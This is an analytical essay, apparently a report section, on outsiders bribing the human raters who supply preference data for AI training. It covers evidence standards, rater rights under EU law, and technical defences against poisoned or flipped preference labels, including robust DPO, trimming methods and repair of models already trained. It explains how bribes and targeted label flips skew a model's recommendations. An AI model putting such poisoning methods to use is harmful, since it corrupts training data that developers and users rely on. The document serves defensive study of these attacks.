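The person who decides the case should answer to neither the project lead nor the vendor manager, and should be able to see all the records and overrule both. The project lead is a poor choice because excluding ratings may delay the project, and a vendor manager is worse because they might be involved. The rater should be able to reply before the decision is made, and a different person should hear any appeal.

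Messages and payment records are the best evidence that a contact took place, while comparisons between earlier and later ratings are better evidence of its effect. Rater testimony is useful for establishing what the stranger said. The decision-maker can combine these with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

$$\frac{P(\text{bribed} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{bribed})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{bribed})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{honest})}$$

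In the earlier audit, 46% of flagged raters had accepted bribes, or odds of about 5 to 6. If investigators find an unexplained payment to one of them, and such payments are ten times as common among bribed raters as among honest ones, the odds become 50 to 6, a probability of 89%. This result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which would be a guess in most inquiries. The factor would be much lower at a vendor where irregular bonuses were normal, as they were on Mercor's Anthropic account.

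### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters when nobody can tell from the records whether an offer influenced the rater. Under a presumption of taint, the developer treats the contacted rater's work as compromised until someone shows that it isn't.

The main argument for making the developer prove that the ratings are clean is that the developer and the vendor hold the logs. They know who judged each comparison, who messaged whom in the official channels, who received a bonus and how each rater judged similar answers last month. A user or regulator who had to prove corruption would need all of this from the companies that would lose by handing it over. Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to keep good records, because missing ones count against it. The burden shouldn't fall on the rater, who can hardly prove that an offer had no effect on her.

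The main argument against a presumption is that an outsider could get honest ratings thrown out just by sending messages. Suppose nobody has taken a bribe, and that 120 of the 200 specialists always prefer the rival's program while 80 always prefer the company's. The company learns which program each specialist prefers and offers money to 40 of the 120. If the developer deletes the ratings of everyone who received an offer, the remaining specialists split 80–80 and the rival's lead disappears.

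If $N$ raters do equal amounts of work and a share $p$ of them prefer the rival, a tie takes $N(2p-1)$ messages, which is also the number of extra votes needed to tie a public leaderboard. The company would have to bribe 34 average specialists to get the same result. Messaging takes slightly more people, but the company doesn't need their consent or have to pay them.

The developer can have the affected comparisons re-rated instead of deleting them. This works well against an outsider who contacts raters at random to make the developer discard data. At five minutes per comparison and $50 an hour, replacing the 1,200 product ratings of 40 specialists would cost about $5,000.

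Re-rating does surprisingly little against targeted messages, however. If the replacements come from the same population, about 24 of the 40 will prefer the rival and 16 the company's product. The totals become 104 to 96, so the rival keeps a narrow lead, but the company can erase it by contacting ten more people. The number of messages it needs is now

$$\frac{N(p-0.5)}{1-p}$$

which comes to 50. Re-rating has raised the requirement by only a quarter, because the people removed all favoured the rival and their replacements don't.

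The raters' earlier work is a better defence, since an outsider can't change ratings submitted before the contact. If the message arrived halfway through the project, the 40 specialists would have supplied 600 product ratings before it and 600 after. By comparing the change in their choices with the change in the other specialists' choices, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about eight percentage points. If their choices didn't shift, the developer would have good grounds to keep their ratings. It would have weaker grounds for keeping a single specialist's ratings, because there would be only 15 from before the message and 15 from after.

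The developer should make one decision about all of a contacted rater's work on the topic, rather than judging each rating separately. The D.C. Circuit in *PATCO* gave some weight to the fact that the improper contact had benefited nobody, but applying that reasoning to each rating would mean keeping only those that went against the apparent briber. If the company had contacted all 200 specialists, keeping only their votes for the rival would leave data that unanimously supported the rival. The rival could even send the offers itself in the company's name, so the developer should be careful about treating the name on a message as proof of who sent it.

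A presumption can also discourage the reports that inquiries depend on. If the specialist loses three weeks' work because she forwarded the message, her colleagues will learn to delete any messages they receive instead of reporting them.

The developer should protect the rater's pay during the inquiry. It can still pay for ratings that it never uses, and move her to comparisons about something else. Suspending her on full pay would cost $1,000 a week if she worked 20 hours at $50 an hour, while reassigning her would cost very little. Reassignment also gives raters less reason to invent an offer than paid leave does. A prompt report should count in her favour, though not conclusively, because a bribed rater could report a different offer to hide the one she accepted.

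A limited presumption seems better than either extreme. It would cover ratings a rater made on the topic after the contact, and the developer could rebut it with earlier ratings or new evidence. It would not create a presumption that the rater did wrong.

### Different thresholds for data and people

The developer needs to decide what to do about the ratings separately from what to do about the rater, because a rating can be compromised without any misconduct. A rater who innocently believed a misleading briefing about a product does not deserve to be dismissed, but the developer may still not want to use her ratings of that product. Mistakes in the two decisions also harm different parties, since the developer wastes money if it deletes honest ratings and an honest rater loses her income if she is dismissed.

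Let $P$ be the probability that a set of ratings is compromised, $C$ the cost of wrongly excluding it and $H$ the cost of wrongly keeping it. Exclusion is a mistake with probability $1-P$, so its expected cost is $(1-P)C$. Keeping the ratings has an expected cost of $PH$. Exclusion is therefore the cheaper choice when $PH > (1-P)C$, or

$$P > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If keeping compromised ratings is nine times as bad as excluding honest ones, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 10%. The same formula, $C/(C+H)$, applies to dismissal, where $C$ is the harm of dismissing an honest rater and $H$ is the harm of keeping a dishonest one. The weights may well reverse here, and if a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as keeping a dishonest rater, the threshold is 90%.

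A flag that is right 46% of the time is well above the first threshold and well below the second, so the developer should exclude the flagged raters' work on the product but take no action affecting their jobs. The table also shows what happens after the earlier audit's second test, which uses fresh ratings.

| Evidence about a rater | Probability of bribery | Ratings on the product | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
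| No flag | 1% | Keep | Keep |
| One flag | 46% | Exclude | Keep |
| One flag, then a pass on the second test | 15% | Exclude | Keep |
| Two flags | 93% | Exclude | Evidence meets the threshold for dismissal |

If the developer relies on the first test alone, it excludes 240 compromised ratings and about 288 honest ones. That is worth doing if keeping a compromised rating is nine times as bad as losing an honest one. Dismissing the same people would put about 48 honest raters out of work to remove 40 bribed ones. A single "more likely than not" standard would handle both decisions badly. At a 46% probability of bribery, the developer would keep the ratings, and at 51% it would dismiss a rater who had a 49% chance of being honest.

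The nine-to-one weights are only examples, and a developer has to estimate its own. Replacing one specialist's 30 product ratings would cost about $125, so $C$ is modest if other specialists are available. $C$ rises sharply if few qualified people remain, or if the raters form a representative panel that would become unbalanced if one were removed. $H$ depends on how close the contest is to the point where the result would flip. When 5% of ratings are compromised and honest raters split 60–40, the rival wins anyway, and each bad rating does less harm than it would near a tie.

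A rater with 26 weeks of work left would lose $26,000 if dismissed. A 90% threshold for dismissal would then imply that keeping a dishonest rater costs about $2,900. The developer can reduce that cost by not giving the rater comparisons about accounting software, which would raise the threshold further.

The formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. The rater suffers most of the loss from a wrongful dismissal, while the developer or vendor loses only the cost of finding a replacement. A company that counted only its own losses could therefore rationally dismiss people on very weak evidence. This is a good reason for the law to give raters rights that don't depend on the company's calculation.

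### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. It allows exceptions, but only with safeguards such as the right to challenge the decision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law, Metikoš (2023) cites guidance from European data protection authorities that human involvement must be more than symbolic and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result.

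The best-known cases involve a similar allegation against Uber drivers. Uber's software flagged the drivers for possible fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. In April 2021, an Amsterdam court treated some of the deactivations as solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

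Other drivers won a fuller ruling from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the earlier stage of that case, describes a process in which two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated a driver. Uber argued that the staff investigated each case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The appeal judges found no evidence that the staff's review was much more than symbolic. An inquiry may therefore need more than two people signing off on a software recommendation.

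Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that a court ordered Uber that October to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day. The penalties arose from the dismissal of two drivers.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the violations included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud without any human involvement. A vendor that automatically locks a rater's account "while we investigate" could be making the same kind of decision. The Dutch authority also objected to automated deactivations over low customer ratings, some of them permanent. NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated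 Systems* reports that Uber maintained it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed, so the decision may change.

The Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers online services that organise paid work for clients and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Rating vendors such as Outlier appear to qualify. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the vendor is based, so it would protect a rater in Madrid who works for an American vendor but not one in Nairobi who works for a European vendor.

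The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. This duty also covers refusals to pay for completed work. A manager who suspends a rater after reading an audit flag would have to explain the decision, even though a human made it. It is less clear whether the platform must give reasons if the only evidence is a colleague's report and no software was involved.

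The worker can also talk to a designated contact person and ask for a review. The platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't. These rights to reasons and review don't extend to "business users", which another EU law defines as people or firms that offer goods or services to consumers through a platform. That exclusion probably doesn't apply to most raters, because they work for companies rather than consumers.

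Rating projects often involve several firms. Under the directive, a person who contracts with an intermediary must have the same level of protection as someone who contracts directly with the platform. This could matter on a project like Lily, where one firm reportedly recruited some of the raters and another paid them.

The directive also shifts the burden of proof, much as *Remmer* does. If a worker shows facts from which a court may presume that the platform dismissed her for using her rights under the directive, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. Courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, which partly solves the problem that companies hold the logs.

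But this protection is for workers who enforce their own rights, and it doesn't clearly cover raters who report an outsider's bribe. A developer that wants to reassure those raters should promise them protection in their contracts.

None of these rules specifies when a developer has to exclude compromised ratings. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Its Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning). An outsider paying raters to skew preference data seems to count as data poisoning, although the article doesn't mention raters, bribery or a burden of proof.

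Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which wouldn't usually include an ordinary chatbot that recommends accounting software. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, treats general-purpose models separately, under Article 55. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a timetable from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

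The high-risk category includes some AI used in employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Software that a vendor uses to identify suspicious raters might therefore face stricter rules than the chatbot those raters help train.

### Telling raters why they are under suspicion

Cox quotes one document with instructions for the people who review ratings on OpenAI projects: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that raters could hide their use of AI more easily if they knew what reviewers were looking for. The document covers what reviewers may say to raters, so people who lose their jobs may still get an explanation. One contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which said that the employer had found problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

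The case for secrecy is strongest for clues that are easy to remove. A rater who learns that reviewers look for repetitive words and unusual punctuation can quickly edit them out. The same document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, which is sensible but makes a short explanation harder to write.

Without reasons, though, an honest rater can't correct a mistake. She might have written repetitively because the guidelines required certain phrases, or finished quickly because she had done similar comparisons all week. She wouldn't know which of these to explain if the letter mentioned only "authenticity". Such a letter would also be hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement for written reasons, if the directive covered her and software had supported the decision.

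Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, made a similar argument in the Amsterdam cases, saying that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The appeal court held that this couldn't justify withholding everything. According to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, the court also rejected the claim that disclosing information about the fraud allegations would undermine the platforms' security. Metikoš explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at a general level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons.

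The court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can be decisive even when a person formally decides, and he points out that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The Platform Work Directive now requires reasons for decisions that software merely supported, which closes much of the gap for the workers it covers.

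A developer can usually show a rater the evidence against her without revealing its detection method. It could tell the specialist that she chose one accounting product in 24 of her last 30 comparisons, give the dates, and say that the change in her choices coincided with a payment. She could then produce an invoice for the payment or explain what was wrong with the rival's answers. The developer wouldn't have to reveal which other products it monitors or how many choices trigger a flag.

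Disclosure is also less dangerous in bribery cases than in cases of AI use. A rater can easily delete punctuation that suggests AI use, but one who hides a bribe by sometimes choosing the rival helps the briber less. In the earlier example, raters who chose the rival 30% of the time had to supply twice as many ratings to force a tie.

A developer can settle much of the remaining dispute by choosing when to tell the rater. It has good reason to keep quiet while it saves logs and runs a second test, since a warning might lead the raters to delete messages or change their behaviour. Meanwhile, it can quarantine the ratings without changing the rater's account or pay. If it then wants to suspend her, she needs to know enough about the allegation and the evidence to answer them.

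## Excluding, correcting and replacing compromised ratings

Suppose the inquiry finds that the company did bribe 50 of the 200 specialists. Their 1,500 ratings, a quarter of those on the company's product, lowered the rival's share from 60% to 45%. The developer now has to repair the data and any model already trained on it.

### The order of repair

1. Quarantine the suspect ratings without deleting them.
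2. Work out which dates and topics the bribe affected.
3. Choose a remedy, such as excluding the ratings or buying new ones.
4. Retrain any model that learned from the ratings, if tests show that they changed it.
5. Check the result against ratings from people whom nobody contacted.
6. Record which ratings changed, why, and who decided.

A developer should quarantine ratings broadly at first, because it can release them later but can't easily remove their effect from a model already trained on them. Holding back all 6,000 accounting ratings would remove only 2% of the project's data, and training could continue on the rest.

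The quarantine also has to cover anything the developer built from the ratings, including majority labels and reward models. If each product comparison has three ratings and a quarter of those ratings are bribed, about 58% of the comparisons ($1-0.75^3$) contain at least one bribed rating. A developer that stored only the majority choices would have to quarantine all of those comparisons, unless it also kept the individual ratings and could remove the bribed ones and recount.

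The start date for suspect work should come from messages and payment records. If the project ran for six weeks at a steady pace, moving that date back by a week would add 250 ratings to the 50 specialists' suspect work, and replacing them would cost about $1,040. The extra week is worth that cost when nobody is sure when the offers began. The topic should also be defined broadly, since the product may turn up in comparisons about payroll or tax advice. Searching the answers for both companies' names would find most of these.

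The record should let somebody else rebuild the dataset from before and after the repair, and see which models were trained on each version. Keeping the excluded ratings also lets the developer restore them if a rater wins an appeal.

### What each remedy does to the result

Each new rating takes five minutes at $50 an hour, so it costs about $4.17. The table assumes that the developer has correctly identified all 50 bribed specialists.

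| Remedy | Ratings removed | Rival's share on the product | Cost of new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 45% | $0 |
| Halve the weight of the 50 specialists' product ratings | 0 | 51% | $0 |
| Exclude their product ratings | 1,500 | 60% | $0 |
| Exclude all their ratings | 15,000 | 60% | $0 |
| Replace their product ratings | 1,500 | 60% | $6,250 |
| Replace all their ratings | 15,000 | 60% | $62,500 |

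Excluding the compromised ratings without replacing them is good value for estimating the overall preference. The 4,500 honest ratings that remain give the rival's share with a standard error of 0.73 percentage points. Collecting 1,500 new ones would cost $6,250 and reduce the standard error only to 0.63 points.

The better reason to buy new ratings is that exclusion leaves individual comparisons short of ratings. After the developer removes the bribed ratings, about 840 of the 2,000 product comparisons still have three ratings, another 840 have two, 280 have one, and 30 have none. Where two honest raters remain, they disagree 48% of the time, so a project that trains on majority choices would have about 400 ties. The project can save money by skipping the roughly 440 comparisons on which the two remaining raters agree, since a third rating couldn't change the majority, and this cuts the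 bill to about $4,400.

The replacement raters should be people who received no offers, and they shouldn't know that they are replacing compromised ratings. Mixing the comparisons into their ordinary work would make it harder for the company to notice the re-rating and send new offers.

Lower weights suit cases in which the developer is unsure about the raters. If each suspect rating counts as a fraction $w$ of an ordinary one, the rival's share is

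$$\frac{2{,}700}{4{,}500 + 1{,}500\,w}$$

and the rival leads whenever $w$ is below 0.6. But a weight is a compromise between two possibilities, and neither of them is that the rater was half bribed. Down-weighting leaves some of the bias in place if the rater took the money and wastes good data if not. It makes most sense when the probability of bribery is near the threshold for exclusion.

In practice, the list of suspects will contain mistakes. The earlier screen caught 40 of the 50 bribed specialists and wrongly flagged about eight of the 150 honest ones. Excluding everyone flagged would raise the rival's share to 56%, restoring the right winner but leaving ten bribed specialists in the pool.

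### When to replace all of a rater's work

Replacing the 50 specialists' other 13,500 ratings would cost another $56,250, which would be wasteful here because they judged everything honestly except the product.

The wider remedy makes sense when the influence wasn't clearly limited to certain ratings. If the outsider asked raters to prefer shorter answers, every comparison is suspect. If somebody else was using the account, the vetted rater judged none of them. The hardest case is an unexplained payment from an unknown source, because the developer doesn't know which topic to examine.

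Having fresh raters judge a sample of 300 of the 13,500 comparisons would cost $1,250 and could help decide whether to exclude the suspects' ratings. If honest raters agree with one another 70% of the time on that kind of work, but the suspects agree with the fresh raters only about half the time, the suspects were probably guessing and their ratings should be excluded. Normal agreement is weaker evidence of innocence, because the effect of a second bribe on some other small topic would barely show up in a sample of 300.

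Even then, the developer may not need to spend $62,500. Excluding all 15,000 ratings without replacing them would remove 5% of the project's data, which is tolerable unless the specialists were the only people qualified to do much of the work.

### Whose opinions exclusion removes

Bribed raters may be unrepresentative of the pool, because an outsider is likely to recruit through a trade association, an online group or a shared language. Suppose 40 of the 200 specialists run small businesses. They honestly prefer the rival 40% of the time, while the other 160 prefer it 65% of the time, so the overall average is still 60%. If the company found most of its recruits through a small-business forum, the 50 bribed specialists might include 30 of the 40 owners.

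Excluding all 50 bribed raters leaves ten owners and 140 others. Owners fall from 20% of the pool to 7%, and the rival's share is 63%, higher than it would be if everyone had rated honestly. The exclusion removes the bribed ratings but also reduces the influence of the people most like the chatbot's users.

Recruiting other owners to do the re-rating is better than counting each remaining owner 3.5 times to restore their 20%. With that weighting, ten people would represent a fifth of the pool, and a single odd or dishonest one could have a large effect on the results. The $6,250 is easiest to justify here, especially if the project claims that its raters represent the public. Filtering out inconsistent raters can similarly shift the majority view, as it did with the harm ratings described earlier.

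### Correcting for random mistakes

Robust training is meant to produce a sound model from data that contains bad ratings, without first identifying them. This is appealing when an audit has found a problem but not the people responsible. Whether it works depends on the kind of error the method assumes.

An early version came from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assumed that chance reverses each label with the same probability ρ, whoever the rater was and whatever the subject. Write $L_{\text{recorded}}$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a comparison as recorded, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ for the loss with the winner and loser swapped. Their method, robust DPO, minimises

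$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \rho\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\rho}$$

Because of the subtraction, the model trains, on average, as if every label were correct. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\rho$ and wrong with probability $\rho$. When the loss is averaged over these two cases, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the loss for the right label has the coefficient $\frac{(1-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{1-2\rho}$, which equals 1.

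This has a price in data. For a simplified class of models with $d$ adjustable parameters and $n$ comparisons, and with good coverage of the possible answers, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best possible model is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

When ρ is 15%, a developer needs about twice as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as with clean data, and when ρ is 40%, 25 times as many. The method also requires a value for ρ, which the researchers suggest choosing by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. In their experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's preference data, the method handled random errors better than ordinary DPO did.

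Bribery breaks the assumption, because it pushes labels in one direction. In the specialist pool, 900 of the 6,000 labels changed, so ρ is 15%. If those changes had been random, the rival's share would have fallen from 60% to 57%, and the correction would have recovered it exactly:

$$\frac{0.57-0.15}{1-0.30} = 60\%$$

The bribed specialists instead reduced it to 45%, and the same correction gives

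$$\frac{0.45-0.15}{1-0.30} \approx 43\%$$

which is farther from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Random errors always pull a split towards 50–50, so the correction pushes it away from 50–50 again. Once the bribes have put the wrong answer ahead, the correction enlarges its lead.

A one-sided correction would work better. If the developer knew that a quarter of the ratings came from people who always chose the product, it could divide 45% by 0.75 and get 60%. If it guessed a fifth, it would get 56%. But the developer would need to know who benefited and roughly how many raters they bribed, and with that much information it could often identify those raters and exclude them.

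### Methods that allow for an adversary

A more cautious approach assumes that an attacker has read the whole dataset and changed the comparisons where changes do the most damage. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let the attacker alter both answers and labels in any way, in up to a fraction ρ of the comparisons. "Offline" means the developer trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect more.

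The method first fits a reward model by trimming, which means setting aside the fraction ρ of comparisons that fit worst, refitting the model to the rest, and repeating until the fit stops improving. When the data are patchy, it then keeps every reward model that fits the data nearly as well, since any of them might be the true one. Finally, it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing answers) that does well even under the least favourable of these reward models.

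The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how well the comparisons represent the choices the trained model will face. The table shows how the error bound shrinks when the corrupted fraction falls from 4% to 1%, with plenty of data and everything else fixed.

| Assumption about coverage | Growth of the bound with ρ | Reduction from 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover every direction in which answers can differ | Slightly worse than ρ | 2.8 times |
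| Bounded generalised coverage ratio, which concerns only the target policy | $\sqrt{\rho}$ | 2 times |
| Low relative condition number, another limited form of coverage | $\rho^{1/4}$ | 1.4 times |

These bounds describe how the error scales, but they are too loose to predict its size in a chatbot. They grow with at least the square of the number of steps in a task, so if every word fragment counts as a step, an answer of 100 fragments multiplies the bound by at least 10,000. The theory assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, and Mandal and colleagues tested it only in preliminary simulations of a grid world. They list trials on language models as future work.

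*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, March 2026) extended the approach to several AI agents that affect one another. Each comparison now includes one preference per agent. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. The error of the learned policies is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

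With full coverage, this error again grows almost in proportion to ρ, multiplied by the number of agents. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, the error grows with $\sqrt{\rho}$, as in the single-agent case. Both algorithms would take too long to run, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster one that keeps the $\sqrt{\rho}$ rate but finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices. This extension would matter to a developer whose agents negotiate or share work and learn from different people's preferences, but it wouldn't help in the accounting example, which has only one chatbot.

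Trimming can also fail in the same way as the random-error correction. If the 6,000 accounting ratings are treated as votes on a single pair of answers, the fitted model predicts that the company's product will win, so the votes for the rival fit worst. Trimming 15% of the data would remove 900 honest votes and lower the rival's share to 35%. Simpler filters share this weakness. For example, Shi and colleagues used a baseline filter that ranks comparisons by the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. If the bribes have already shaped the reward model, this filter will treat the honest choices as mistakes.

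No algorithm can determine the rival's honest share from the votes alone, because they are consistent with any value from 27% to 60%, depending on who did the bribing. Any method would give the same estimate whether the true share was 27% or 60%, so it would be off by at least 16 percentage points in one of those cases. More ratings with the same mixture of honest and bribed votes wouldn't help. Narrowing the range requires other evidence, such as a payment record or fresh ratings.

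### A defence against chosen label flips

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai propose a defence against their earlier attack, in which they worked out the fewest labels an attacker must swap. They assume that the attacker swaps at most $K$ labels among $N$ comparisons, and that the defender knows $K$ but not which labels changed.

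Their method relies on a property of log-linear models, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Swapping a label changes that comparison's pull on the model by a fixed amount,

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features and β is DPO's drift penalty, as before. The amount is the same whichever answer won, so the developer can calculate it without knowing whether anyone swapped the label.

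Trim-K deletes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$, whether or not they look suspicious. Soft-Trim-K keeps them with reduced weights. Deletion limits what an attacker can do, but it also discards honest data. If $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \dots$ are the scores from largest to smallest, and δ is the largest score that survives, then the total pull on the model differs from that of the full clean dataset by at most

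$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first fraction accounts for the lost data, and the second for swapped labels among the remaining comparisons. Yang and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how far the finished model can be from the clean one, provided that training stays within a bounded region.

With no defence, $K$ swaps can change the pull by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$. The Trim-K bound includes this same sum, so it is never lower than the bound for the undefended model. A tighter version exists, but calculating it requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods, so the case for trimming rests on experiments.

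Log-linear models were trained on 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels swapped in three ways. The table shows how far each model is from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data. "Penalty" means an extra training term that discourages moving away from the starting model.

| Training method | Random swaps | Swaps with the largest effect | Swaps aimed at a target model |
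|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Robust DPO (2024) | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best of these methods against random swaps and by far the worst against targeted ones. Trim-K nearly eliminated the damage when the attacker chose exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes, but against the targeted attack it caught only 42% of the swapped labels and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement in the last column came from the penalty. WDPO, an existing method designed for changes in whose preferences the data reflect, did slightly better still at 0.103.

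A defence can also do more harm than the attack. In smaller tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty ended up farther from the clean model than ordinary DPO did when 5% of labels were swapped, but closer when 20% or 30% were. The developer also has to choose $K$. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards good data.

Trim-K would do little about the accounting bribes. It doesn't take into account which answer won, so it would delete honest and bribed ratings of the same comparison alike and leave the rival at about 45%. It might delete neither, because two answers that differ mainly in the product they recommend probably have similar features and low scores. The guarantee also doesn't cover large language models, in which the effect of a swapped label changes during training.

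### Models already trained on the ratings

The defences above act on data before or during training. Their results don't show how to repair a model that has already been trained on bribed ratings. Developers should treat any such repair as unproven until their own tests confirm that it worked.

The most reliable option is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the bribed ratings entered training, and repeat the later stages with corrected data. In RLHF this means refitting the reward model first, because the old one would reintroduce the same bias. The developer also has to check whether the biased model generated answers for later comparisons or examples for another model to imitate, since these could carry the bias into the new training data even if the checkpoint is clean.

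Fine-tuning the current model on corrected data takes less compute, and for log-linear models there is a good argument that it eventually works. The proofs by Yang and colleagues use a standard result that each training step on the same data shrinks the distance between two models by at least a fixed proportion, if the data constrain the model in every direction. If each step removed 0.1% of the distance between the biased model and a clean one, about 2,300 steps would remove 90% of it. Progress could be much slower on accounting software, which appears in only 2% of the comparisons. The guarantee doesn't extend to large neural networks, because two of them can end up different after training on identical data.

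If the developer uses the biased model as the starting model, the penalty for drifting from it preserves the bias. The earlier formula for an ideally trained model gives the size of this effect, assuming the reward model has been fully corrected.

| Strength of the penalty | Rival's share of answers, clean starting point | Rival's share of answers, biased starting point |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 60% | 55% |
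| τ = 0.1 | 98% | 89% |

Fine-tuning should therefore measure drift from the clean checkpoint, even if it begins with the biased model's weights.

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model without repeating the training. One approach estimates how far further training on the remaining ratings would move the model, then makes that change in a single step. This works almost perfectly for a single pair of answers. One step of Newton's method (the slope divided by the curvature) moves the biased score gap between the rival and the product from −0.20 to 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% share. A large model has billions of parameters that affect one another, so the developer can only approximate the curvature, and a single step may be inaccurate.

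A cruder approach is to train the model to get the bribed ratings wrong, but this has no natural stopping point. Every bribed rating favoured the product, so continuing for long enough would bias the chatbot the other way, and it would recommend the rival however good the product was.

### Checking that the repair worked

The repaired model should match what uncontacted raters prefer, and the developer shouldn't decide in advance which product ought to win. Testing this requires new ratings from people who had no part in the original project or the repair, ideally recruited through another vendor. Testing the model against the replacement ratings would show only that it had learned them.

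If the failure is complete and the data show a 45% share when the true share is 60%, about 70 fresh ratings, costing less than $300, give an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A partial failure costs more to detect. If the developer missed ten bribed specialists and the data still show 56%, the developer needs about 1,200 fresh ratings, costing $5,000, for the same chance of detection.

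Asking the repaired chatbot which program to buy is a necessary test, but it can be falsely reassuring. With τ at 0.1, an ideally trained model would recommend the rival in 92% of its answers if the data showed a 56% preference for it, and in 98% if the data showed 60%. Either result would look like a successful repair compared with the 12% before it.

The reward model gives a finer measure. The developer can write pairs of equally good answers that differ only in whether they recommend the promoted product or a rival, then subtract the promoted product's score from the rival's to get the reward margin. In the simple model, the margin is −0.20 with all the bribes included, 0.24 after the partial repair and 0.41 after a complete one. Real reward models won't reproduce these values, so the developer needs to compare the margin with that of a model trained without any of the suspect ratings.

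Retraining may stretch or compress all of a model's scores, which changes the margins even if the repair has not worked. Measuring margins on unaffected topics as well helps to separate this rescaling from the effect of the repair. For example, if the margins on poetry and cooking have also doubled, a doubled margin on accounting software is no evidence that the bribes have stopped affecting the scores.
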